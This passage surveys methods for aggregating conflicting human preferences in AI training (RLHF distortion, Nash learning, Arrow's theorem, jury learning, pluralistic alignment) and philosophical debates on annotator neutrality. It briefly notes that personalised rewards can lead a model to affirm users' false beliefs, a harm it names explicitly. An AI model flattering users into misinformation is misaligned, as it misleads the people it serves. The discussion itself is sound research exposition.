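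Keeping the policy close to the reference model can make the outcome much worse. Suppose 97 of 100 people have utilities of 1 for answer C, 0.2 for A and 0 for B, while the other three care only about B. With $\gamma = 5$, 71% choose A over B in a direct comparison. But if C is about 150 times as common in the sample as A or B, almost every judgment of A or B compares it with C. A wins 3.2% of these comparisons and B wins 3.6%, so the reward model scores B above A. If the reference model hardly ever produces C, the policy can't move far towards it and has to choose between A and B. Training then favours B, the answer preferred by only three people, because of how the answers were sampled, even though B's average utility is less than a sixth of A's.

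In cases like this, distortion grows exponentially with $\gamma$. If the developer draws the two answers in a pair in a correlated way, distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed $\gamma$. The example depends on a mismatch between the compared answers and those the reference model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. They think the warning also applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Chatbot Arena samples new and highly ranked models more often.

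Collecting a little more data from each annotator would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions. The time a person takes to choose also gives information about how strongly they feel.

### Lotteries and Nash learning

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks the colours red, blue, green, a second ranks them green, red, blue, and a third ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so there is no Condorcet winner. All three colours have the same Borda score, so chance variation in training would determine which one the model ranks highest.

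A maximal lottery responds to such a cycle with probabilities, in this case a third for each colour. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Let $M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$ be the margin by which people prefer $y$ to $z$. A lottery $p$ over answers is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\; z\sim q}\big[M(y,z)\big] \ge 0$$

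No other way of choosing answers beats the maximal lottery on average. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, so the five people in the first example get blue every time.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this to language models. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In practice, the developer trains the policy against versions of itself and penalizes it for drifting from the reference model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery, and in controlled experiments their models' outputs matched the majority preference where those of standard RLHF did not.

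Nash learning also has the lowest distortion that the bound allows, however the developer samples the comparisons and whatever the reference model. The proof is short. Write $U$ for average utility. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, the win rate of any policy $\pi$ against any other policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \gamma\left[\tfrac14\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\gamma) - \frac12}{\gamma}$$

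The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. When $\pi'$ is that policy, the left side is at least zero, so the highest average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's. This factor equals the lower bound. In the example with 20 people who care only about A, Nash learning can still miss A, but the highest average utility is at most 2.5 times what Nash learning achieves.

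In return, developers give up a single score for each answer. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, regard this score as the main product of reward modelling because it lets developers evaluate answers that nobody has judged. In a cycle, users who ask the same question get different answers by chance. Exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can, however close they are.

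A maximal lottery protects minorities only when majority preferences form a cycle. If 51 of 100 people prefer one answer to every other, the lottery gives that answer all the probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes aligning models with each group in proportion to its share of the population.

The choice between RLHF and Nash learning matters only when people differ in ways that one set of scores can't represent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if a Bradley-Terry model fits the population's choices, there is a Condorcet winner, and fully optimised RLHF and Nash learning both select it.

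### What Arrow's theorem implies

Each of these rules has an unattractive property, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 explains part of the reason. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and a finite group of at least two people. No rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking, without cycles.
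- If everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, the group ranks $x$ above $y$.
- The group's order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each person orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two alternatives always becomes the group's.

Borda fails the third condition, as the effect of green showed, and so does Copeland. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies the condition but can produce cycles. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict by giving probabilities instead of a ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt (2020) that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries.

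Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding that a system based on direct public input is impossible. Different conditions matter for different decisions, and developers can choose which to relax. They consider some classic requirements less pressing for RLHF, including resistance to strategic voting. In the first example, the three people who prefer blue could make it win under Borda by pretending to rank red last, which would change the scores to 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red. Siththaranjan and colleagues count this incentive to misreport rankings among the dangers of RLHF, but Dai and Fleisig think it matters less when there are very many possible answers and the result is a score for each.

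The theorem also applies only to rankings. If developers could measure strength of preference on a scale comparable between people, they could rank answers by average utility, and Arrow's result would not rule this out. The theorem holds even if every ranking is fully informed and sincere, so it does not depend on bias.

### What each rule does with a remaining bias

A rule for combining judgments treats biased votes like any others, so the bias of the annotators who prevail also reaches the model. Suppose that in one pool of 100 annotators, 60 have a bias of 1 point towards length and 40 have none, and that a long and a short answer are equally good. In a second pool, the short answer is better by 0.2 points, and only five annotators are biased, but by 10 points. The table assumes many votes per pair, $\beta = 0.5$ for the first row, and no drift penalty for the other rows.

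| Rule | Long answers when 60 of 100 have a mild bias | Long answers when 5 of 100 have a strong bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward fitted to all votes | 76% | 46% (40% without the bias) |
| Majority label for each pair | Always | Never |
| Maximal lottery or Nash learning | Always | Never |
| Highest average score, if annotators reported strengths | Always | Always |

None of the rules removes a bias that most annotators share, though here too a reward fitted to all the votes enlarges it less than the majority rules do.

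A strong bias in a few annotators affects comparisons much less because, as with the five dialect speakers, feeling more strongly doesn't add votes. But these few can decide the result when everyone else is undecided. If the two answers were equally good, the other 95 would split evenly, the long answer would win 52.5% of the votes, and the majority rules would choose it every time.

With three or more answers, Borda can also let a biased minority prevail or stop a biased majority. If prejudice explains why two of the five people put red first, their biased choice wins under Borda but loses under Copeland's rule. If prejudice instead explains why the other three put blue first, the biased choice loses under Borda and wins under Copeland's rule.

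Dai and Fleisig suggest treating annotator bias as another source of distortion, in which an annotator judges as if a feature mattered more or less than it does. The developer looks for scores that would work tolerably well under any plausible bias of this kind, but would still have to specify which biases are plausible.

Measuring strength of preference would help the low-income students who need to know about the Pell Grant, but it would also help five people with a fixation on length, as the last row of the table shows. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this danger of catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

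## Methods that keep several perspectives

Any rule that turns conflicting judgments into one ranking lets some people's preferences prevail over others'. Another family of methods keeps the preferences separate, so that a model can present several of them or a developer can choose among them later. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, call this approach perspectivist. Perspectivists treat the variation between people's labels as information, whereas older practice averages the labels to recover one correct label. Treating the average as the truth makes anyone far from it look statistically biased, even an annotator who may understand a post better than the others do because it is about their own community. In that case, the average may reflect the other annotators' prejudice.

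### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could handle disagreement. Suppose a user asks whether schools should ban phones, and 50% of the population want a full ban, 30% would allow phones at lunch, and 20% want no ban.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as that of a parent who wants to reach a child in an emergency. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often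 as the population does, so half of its replies would favour a full ban. Such a model is useful for piloting a survey, but someone who wants advice would get an opinion picked at random from the public's.

Each aim requires a decision before training starts. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if that range is drawn badly, a fringe view gets the same space as a well-supported one. Someone also has to choose which perspectives a model may adopt, and broad ones such as "conservative" invite stereotypes. Matching a distribution of opinions requires a population to match, and it is unclear which population that would be for a product like ChatGPT. A model that matched the distribution would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

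*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works and shows that whether a model matches people's views depends on which population it is compared with. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour a ban. A model that reverses the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50%. Only 29 of the works specified both an aim and a measured group of people to compare the model with. Four of these tested whether a model covers the range of reasonable views, but none did so for a particular country or subgroup.

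Ordinary alignment training can make models' answers match a population's less closely. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, before and after this training, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For answers from the United States, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models. It hardly changed for GPT-3, whose trained version came closer to people on a personality questionnaire. One likely reason for the increases is that the ideal policy enlarges majorities. With $\beta = 0.1$, if 60% of annotators prefer one of two answers that the reference model gives equally often, the ideal policy chooses that answer over the other 98% of the time.

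Developers have tried several ways to cover multiple views in one response. Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines a general model with smaller ones for particular communities, and a further model summarises the result. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses RLHF to train a single small model to present several perspectives. Sometimes a better answer makes it unnecessary to present several views. Fleisig and colleagues describe one annotator who wants an answer free of discrimination and another who wants a concise one. The two may disagree about the answers they are shown, but a third answer could satisfy both.

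### Predicting each annotator, then choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, an influential early method from content moderation, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. The person running the system then decided whose predicted ratings should count. Their data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators who had also described their background.

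The model receives the comment, the annotator's ID and the annotator's groups, such as gender and political affiliation. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating. The group information helps with annotators who rated few comments, while the ID lets the model learn how a person differs from their groups.

To judge a new comment, the operator decides how many seats each group gets on a jury of, say, twelve people. The system fills the seats with annotators from those groups, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of these averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little effect.

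Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors that the dataset implied and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. Their model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. The standard model was at a disadvantage in that comparison because it makes a single prediction for people who disagree. But the new model also predicted the average rating better, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. These results show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the changed verdicts were improvements.

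The same idea could work for preference training. Sorensen and colleagues point out that once a developer has a predicted score from every juror and a rule for combining them, the combined score can serve as an ordinary reward.

### Scores with a spread

Most preference datasets don't record who made each judgment. For these, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores. In one version it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and training maximises the probability of the recorded choices under

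$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function. If the means differ by 1, the better answer wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. An answer whose comparisons stay close to even, whether the alternative is good or bad, therefore ends up with a large spread.

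The researchers summarise the spread over a whole dataset as

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } s^2}$$

which is 1 when the answers alone explain the scores, and lower when something unrecorded also affects them. They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. For this version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness judgments, 0.77 on the harmlessness judgments, and 0.53 on both together. The model had detected the conflict without knowing which instruction an annotator had received.

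A developer can use the spread to avoid answers that some annotators would strongly reject, by giving each answer a score near the bottom of its range. The researchers tested this on prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A version of the new method that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores did so for 32% of the prompts when it used the average score and 13% when it used the bottom of the range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was the same either way.

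The same caution would fail the low-income students who need to know about the Pell Grant. Most users lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, so the lowest value in the range is −1 if the chatbot includes the information and 0 if it doesn't. A cautious chatbot would therefore omit it. A wide spread also doesn't show who disagrees or why. It could come from two opposed groups or from people who often contradict themselves. Gordon and colleagues object to relying on distributions because someone making a decision usually needs to know who is on each side.

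### Sorting annotators into types

A mixture model assumes that annotators belong to a few types and estimates what each type prefers. EM-DPO, one of the methods that Ferrara and colleagues compared with BA-DPO, trains a separate policy for each type. It needs comparisons labeled with annotator IDs, but nobody has to define the types in advance. It starts with provisional policies, calculates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, retrains every policy with the judgments weighted by these probabilities, and repeats.

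Suppose one type of annotator picks the long answer 73% of the time, the other type picks it 27% of the time, and both are equally common. If an annotator picks the long answer in a single comparison, there is a 73% chance that they belong to the first type. If they pick it in four of five comparisons, the chance is 95%. Sorting annotators into types therefore takes several judgments from each, and even then it can fail. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment, EM-DPO put nearly all of the sixty simulated annotators into one type.

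Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that EM-DPO comes with no guarantees and needs additional assumptions to identify the types. Part of the problem is that two-way choices can hide the types completely. Take three answers, and suppose that half the population gives A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, while the other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. In any pair the two halves cancel out, so each answer wins 50% of the time. The same happens if C is the answer in the middle, or if everyone is indifferent. The populations differ once each person picks a favourite from all three, assuming that an answer's odds of being the favourite are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$:

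| Population | Each answer's share in any pair | A is the favourite | B is the favourite | C is the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between A and C, with B in the middle | 50% | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Split between A and B, with C in the middle | 50% | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Linking two judgments by the same person would also help here. In the first population, people who pick A over B will usually also pick B over C, but in the second, people who pick A over B will usually pick C over B.

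### Protecting the worst-off group

Once a developer knows the groups, or has estimated them, the policy can aim to serve the least satisfied one. Sorensen and colleagues present a family of formulas that runs from the ordinary average to this extreme. If $v_i$ is the value, always positive, that person $i$ gets from an answer, then

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

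The formula gives the average at $\alpha = 0$ and the geometric mean at $\alpha = 1$. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more weight to people who get little, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest value counts. Suppose one answer is worth 10 to nine people and 1 to the tenth, while another is worth 6 to all ten. The first scores higher on average, by 9.1 to 6. The second scores higher at $\alpha = 2$, by 6 to 5.3, and in the limit, by 6 to 1.

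In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind used functions of this kind when they trained a model to write statements that a group could agree on. Participants preferred these to any statement an individual had written.

Protecting the worst-off group prevents the majority from outvoting it, but doesn't remove a bias that every group shares. Group-DRO, which focuses training on the groups whose votes the policy fits worst, undid little of the shift towards particular names in the signature experiment. The group that is hardest to please also gets something close to a veto. If the least satisfied people are those who object to dialect in serious answers, this rule will keep dialect out of those answers.

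### Which single reward is well defined

The worst-off group is also hard to identify, because comparisons show how much better one answer is than another for each person, but not how well off that person is. Suppose that answers X and Y are worth 4 and 2 to one group, and 1 and 2 to another. The lowest value is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so Y wins. Now add 5 to both of the second group's values, which changes none of its choices. The lowest value is now 4 for X and 2 for Y, so X wins, whereas ranking by average value puts X first in both cases.

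Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards, possibly with a constant added, give the same ranking of answers for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Taking the lowest reward or multiplying the rewards does not guarantee the same ranking. The researchers recommend the plain average because unequal weights need a special justification. They add that the choice of method is ultimately a social one, and that a policymaker might well give disadvantaged people more weight.

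A developer can still protect the worst-off group by fixing a zero point, for instance by measuring how much each group gains over the reference model's answers. Like the anchors for shared bias, this zero point is an assumption from outside the votes. The plain average also depends on such an assumption, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a person's reward gap from how consistently they choose. Someone who picks the better answer 88% of the time has a gap of 2, and someone who picks it 62% of the time has a gap of 0.5. The first person therefore counts four times as much in the average, even if both care equally and the second is only less attentive.

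Ordinary DPO doesn't maximise this average, because it fits the average of people's choice probabilities. The researchers illustrate the difference with three equally common types of user and summaries of three lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for those who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for those who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for those who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
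| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, yet it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. Two of the three types mildly prefer it to a long summary, and the third type's strong preference can't add more than one vote. If the reference model gives all three summaries equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a policy based on the average reward gives medium summaries 2% of the time, while DPO gives them 36% of the time. Like the Borda count, DPO is sensitive to which answers the developer compares. In an analysis of 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the winner for 136 questions.

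No method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, but a little information about annotators brings a developer closer. It is enough to know that the same person made two of the judgments. If a population splits evenly over a pair, its members may all be indifferent, or half may firmly want each answer. Asked twice, indifferent people contradict themselves half the time, whereas firm ones hardly ever do. The judgments needn't be literal repeats, because Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how one person's choices in different comparisons go together. From this they estimate the variance $V$ of the reward gap between people, and correct DPO's prediction:

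$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. For medium against long summaries, $\bar\Delta$ is −0.33 and $V$ is 3.56. Without the correction, a policy with the right average would predict that medium summaries win 42% of the time. The correction raises this to 49%, close to the actual 50.3%, so training pushes the policy away from the right average much less.

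Better still, a developer could have every type of user judge every pair. The method for this case keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. This sounds like the screening that discards minority opinions, but here the frequency of each unanimous verdict reflects how strongly every type feels. The probabilities of independent choices multiply, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } y_1)}{P(\text{all prefer } y_2)} = e^{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_m}$$

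where $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for type $u$. Dividing the exponent by the number of types gives the average gap exactly. For medium against long summaries, the exponent is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, and a third of that is −0.33.

All three types agree on this pair only 9% of the time, so this method leaves the other 91% of the judgments unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-like loss that is certain to find the right policy given enough data must ignore the pairs on which people disagree. To use all the judgments, a developer can train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the data with the averages, and then run DPO.

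The researchers tested the unanimity method on a language model with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The unanimity method agreed with the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous data. This comparison doesn't account for the extra labeling the unanimity method needs. To build its training set, the researchers repeatedly drew the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, which real annotators would find tiresome.

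### Personalised rewards and the people they fit badly

A developer who can tell users apart may not need an average at all. A personalised reward model takes the user $u$ as an additional input and trains on that user's choices:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w;u) - r(x,y_l;u)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the user chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. New users have no history, so some methods adapt to them from a few examples. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes one such method, Group Preference Optimization, which trains a model to adjust to a group's preferences from a handful of that group's judgments.

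In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) do without the judgments too. They name a group, such as a country's population, and have a language model guess its answers to survey questions. They then search for the set of answers in which each one is easiest to predict from the others, and give it to a chat model as examples of what the group thinks. On questions about national opinion, the chat model predicted a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers. The two kinds of examples also worked about equally well on three other datasets.

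The average hides large differences between groups. The method clearly improved results for Turkey and Jordan, but not significantly for Nigeria, Russia or US political independents, and it made results for Brazil worse. The researchers recommend asking people directly about the questions on which the model is least certain. Success was also measured by predicting a country's most common answer, which misses much of the purpose of pluralism because it leaves out the people there who disagree with that answer.

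The broadest evidence on who is left out comes from *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 15 algorithms predicted individual annotators' missing ratings in 46 English text datasets. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. Each annotator's disagreement score was the average share of the other annotators who had rated the same text differently. For each standard deviation increase in this score, the squared error rose by 0.025 (confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), on a scale where 1 is the square of the full rating range. The number of ratings an annotator had contributed made no significant difference.

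One plausible reason is that algorithms compensate for scarce data by pulling everyone's estimate towards the average. Suppose the average bias towards long answers is 1, and the algorithm moves each estimate 30% of the way there. An annotator with a bias of 1.2 gets an estimate of 1.14, which is off by only 0.06, while one with a bias of −2 gets −1.1, which is off by 0.9.

But the disagreement score would also be high for someone who clicks at random, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the extra error falls on people with steady but unpopular views, whom pluralism is meant to serve. It is also correlational, so it can't establish that people could withhold their data without getting worse predictions. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This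 may well raise accuracy, but where the guidelines suppress real differences of opinion, accuracy rises because there are fewer perspectives to predict.

### Whose bias, and who chooses the jury

A method that preserves someone's perspective also preserves their bias. If a user enjoys hearing that they are right, a reward personalised to them will favour agreement with their false beliefs. Fleisig and colleagues write that personalisation changes the structure of the normative problem but doesn't avoid it. Few people would object to a model that explains science differently to children and graduates, but a model that supports whatever misinformation a user already believes does harm. Developers still have to decide when to personalise, and they can't tell from a user's choices alone which habits the user would be glad to lose.

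Juries have the same problem. In the earlier example, 95 annotators picked the version in the user's dialect 27% of the time, and five dialect speakers always picked it. Suppose an operator fills a jury of twelve from these two groups. With three dialect speakers, the dialect version gets 45% of the votes on average, and with four it gets 51%. Adding the fourth speaker changes the outcome because the other jurors' dislike of the dialect counts for less, not because it has been corrected. An operator with other sympathies could use the same software to seat only people who find racist posts harmless, and Gordon and colleagues claim benefits only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

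*Jury Learning* answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that every classifier already has a jury. Under majority voting, the jury is whoever happened to label the data, and nobody had to defend that choice. Jury learning makes the operator state the jury's composition, and its interface calculates the smallest change in composition that would reverse a verdict. The dialect speakers could learn that one more seat would reverse the verdict, and argue for it. Fleisig and colleagues likewise expect explicit decision rules to be easier to define and contest than rules hidden in an average.

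I think this is a good answer to anyone who considers averaging neutral. It is less reassuring for users, who can dispute a jury's composition only if the operator publishes it and has some reason to listen. Their objections are also limited to the annotator traits that the data recorded. No one can reserve jury seats for dialect speakers if the developer never asked annotators how they speak, and asking means collecting personal information from people who may already have reasons to be wary.

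Fleisig and colleagues also want developers to state where acceptable disagreement ends. In their example, annotators may label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". For hate speech, people disagree about the limit itself, so whoever sets it takes a side before any jurors vote.

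## Whether any annotator can be neutral

A developer who has to draw that limit, or who needs unbiased judgments as an anchor, might look for a neutral annotator. Whether one exists depends on which of at least four meanings of "neutral" the developer has in mind, since an annotator can be neutral in one sense and thoroughly biased in another.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

In the most modest sense, an annotator is neutral if one named attribute doesn't affect their choices, so that $\theta_k$ is zero. Developers can test this with pairs that differ only in that attribute, such as the same answer signed once with a woman's name and once with a man's. A neutral annotator picks each version about half the time. The test needs many pairs, because a bias of 0.3 raises the favored version's share only to 57%, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 350 pairs. Length is harder to test because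 lengthening an answer also changes other things about it. An annotator who is neutral about names may still mark down answers written in a dialect.

"Neutral" can also mean judging the way a typical member of some population does. A developer can test this by comparing the annotator's choices with those of a random sample from that population. In the dialect example, 95 of the pool's 100 members mark the dialect down. If the pool resembles the population, an annotator who does the same is neutral in this sense, and one with no feelings about the dialect is an outlier. Sometimes a population has no typical member. If half of it always picks the long answer and the other half always picks the short one, the population picks the long answer 50% of the time, but no individual does.

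Moral philosophers have described a more demanding kind of neutrality. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth precisely defined an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, has no personal stake and no passions that favour one party, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because he wanted to define rightness by the observer's reactions, and the definition would have been circular if the observer already knew what was right. As the philosopher Jason Kawall explains, such theories hold that an action is right *because* the observer would approve of it, so the approval is not just evidence that the action is right.

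No annotator is an ideal observer, so nobody can test for this directly, but a developer can still look for ways a judgment falls short. If an annotator marks down the dialect, the developer can explain that it has a consistent grammar, ask the annotator to imagine being the user, and repeat the question a week later. If the verdict changes, ignorance, lack of imagination or mood probably influenced the original. If it stays the same, it has passed three checks, but an ideal observer might still disagree. Firth's list also doesn't obviously guarantee that two ideal observers would agree with each other.

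Neutrality can also mean applying an agreed rule fairly, as referees and judges are supposed to do. Developers want this kind of neutrality from annotators when they issue strict guidelines. Röttger and colleagues, as described by Fleisig and colleagues, call this "prescriptive" annotation and distinguish it from "descriptive" annotation, which invites people to give their own opinions. To test whether annotators fairly apply a rule against insulting political parties, a developer can swap the party names and see whether the verdict changes.

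Even a clear rule leaves room for judgment. Fleisig and colleagues report an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which one group judged whether an outfit matched a description and another judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. The second group was less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than the first was to say that it matched the description. The second group seems to have considered the consequences, though nobody had asked them to. An annotator can also apply a bad rule perfectly. If the rule is that standard language is always better, even the fairest annotator will mark down every answer in dialect.

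### The case against a view from nowhere

In the best-known attack on neutrality, *Situated Knowledges*, the historian of science Donna Haraway (1988) calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". Her argument starts from vision. An insect's compound eye, a dog's eye with few colour receptors and a satellite camera each pick up some things and miss others, so none gives an unmediated picture of what is there. Haraway holds that knowledge works the same way, and that people who claim to have no standpoint have usually failed to notice theirs. A standpoint is easiest to overlook for people whose traits count as normal. In the dialect example, a developer would probably record that five annotators speak a dialect and leave the field blank for the other 95, although everyone speaks some variety of the language.

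Haraway denies that this makes all claims equally good, though readers sometimes take it that way. She had been drawn to the view that scientific claims are only moves in a struggle for power, but found that it left feminists unable to say anything true about the world. Feminists, she writes, "have to insist on a better account of the world". She argues that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", because people who say where they are looking from can be held responsible for what they claim to see, and others can check it from elsewhere. In *Situated Knowledges*, she wants people looking from different places to correct each other's views, and rules out only "the god trick".

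The phrase "view from nowhere" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Critics of neutrality often cite him, but he only partly agrees with them. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) describes objectivity as a method that people can apply to different degrees. We step back from our view of something and form a new conception that includes both the thing and our view of it. The old view then becomes an appearance, which we can confirm or correct. An annotator who thinks an answer written in dialect sounds careless might step back and notice that their schooling taught them to hear the dialect that way. Stepping back again, they might see their own reaction and a dialect speaker's as two responses to the same text.

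Nagel uses physics to show both the power and the limits of this method. Physicists set aside how things look, feel and taste to humans, and so arrived at a description that creatures with other senses could share. But the description leaves out those experiences, which are also part of reality. Some things are best understood from a less detached position, and insisting on detachment there produces what Nagel calls a false objectification. A developer who replaced the question "Is this humiliating?" with a count of rude words would make this mistake, because the count would be easy to reproduce but would miss polite humiliation.

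We can understand other people's experiences as experiences by using our imagination and treating our own point of view as one among many. Nagel warns that imagination has limits. He also defends the objectivity of ethics in the same series of lectures, so he gives critics an argument against complete detachment, but not against trying to become more detached. His later book, *The View from Nowhere*, is about how to reconcile the detached and personal standpoints, since people have both.

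Feminist standpoint theorists, among them Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, go further than Haraway's general point about perspective and argue that some social positions make certain facts easier to discover. A domestic worker has to understand her employer's household as well as her own, while the employer can get by knowing little about the worker's. Most standpoint theorists add that people reach a standpoint by reflecting on their situation, often together, and not just by belonging to a group. Harding uses the term "strong objectivity" for her demand that researchers examine their own social position as critically as their data. She thinks ordinary objectivity is too weak because it catches the biases on which researchers differ but misses those they share.

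This theory predicts that annotators exposed to a harm will often recognise it sooner than others. The evidence so far is mixed. Munir and colleagues recruited people for their direct experience of a topic, and these annotators found the posts more relevant to themselves than others did, but no more harmful. This counts against the idea that identity alone gives insight, but it is less of a problem for theorists who think a standpoint requires reflection.

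### Asking annotators where they stand

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to preference data in *Label from Somewhere*. They object that forms recording age or gender don't show which parts of a person's background mattered for a particular judgment. They propose asking annotators this at the moment of judgment, a method called reflexive annotating.

Thirty crowdworkers began by naming their ethnicity, gender and ability and noting how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary's job and one for a beauty product. Next, they reread both, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each passage with the relevant parts of their identity, and explained the connection. The task took 32 minutes on average. Five participants also gave hour-long interviews.

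The part of a person's identity that mattered could change from text to text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the other text. The same words could also affect people in opposite ways. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". This made one participant feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, but another took it as an accusation that she wasn't pretty enough. Several participants said what they could not judge well, such as the difficulties of disabled people. But some found the reflection painful or felt guilty about their advantages, and others wrote only a word or two.

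The study shows that annotators can connect their judgments with their lives when asked, but not how far their lives caused those judgments. The instructions included the question "How did my social identity shape this perception?", which assumes that it did, and people are often wrong about why they reached a conclusion. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had deliberately filled both texts with cues about discrimination. The tags were also unreliable. One woman explained that the beauty advertisement excluded people on low incomes, then tagged the passage with her gender.

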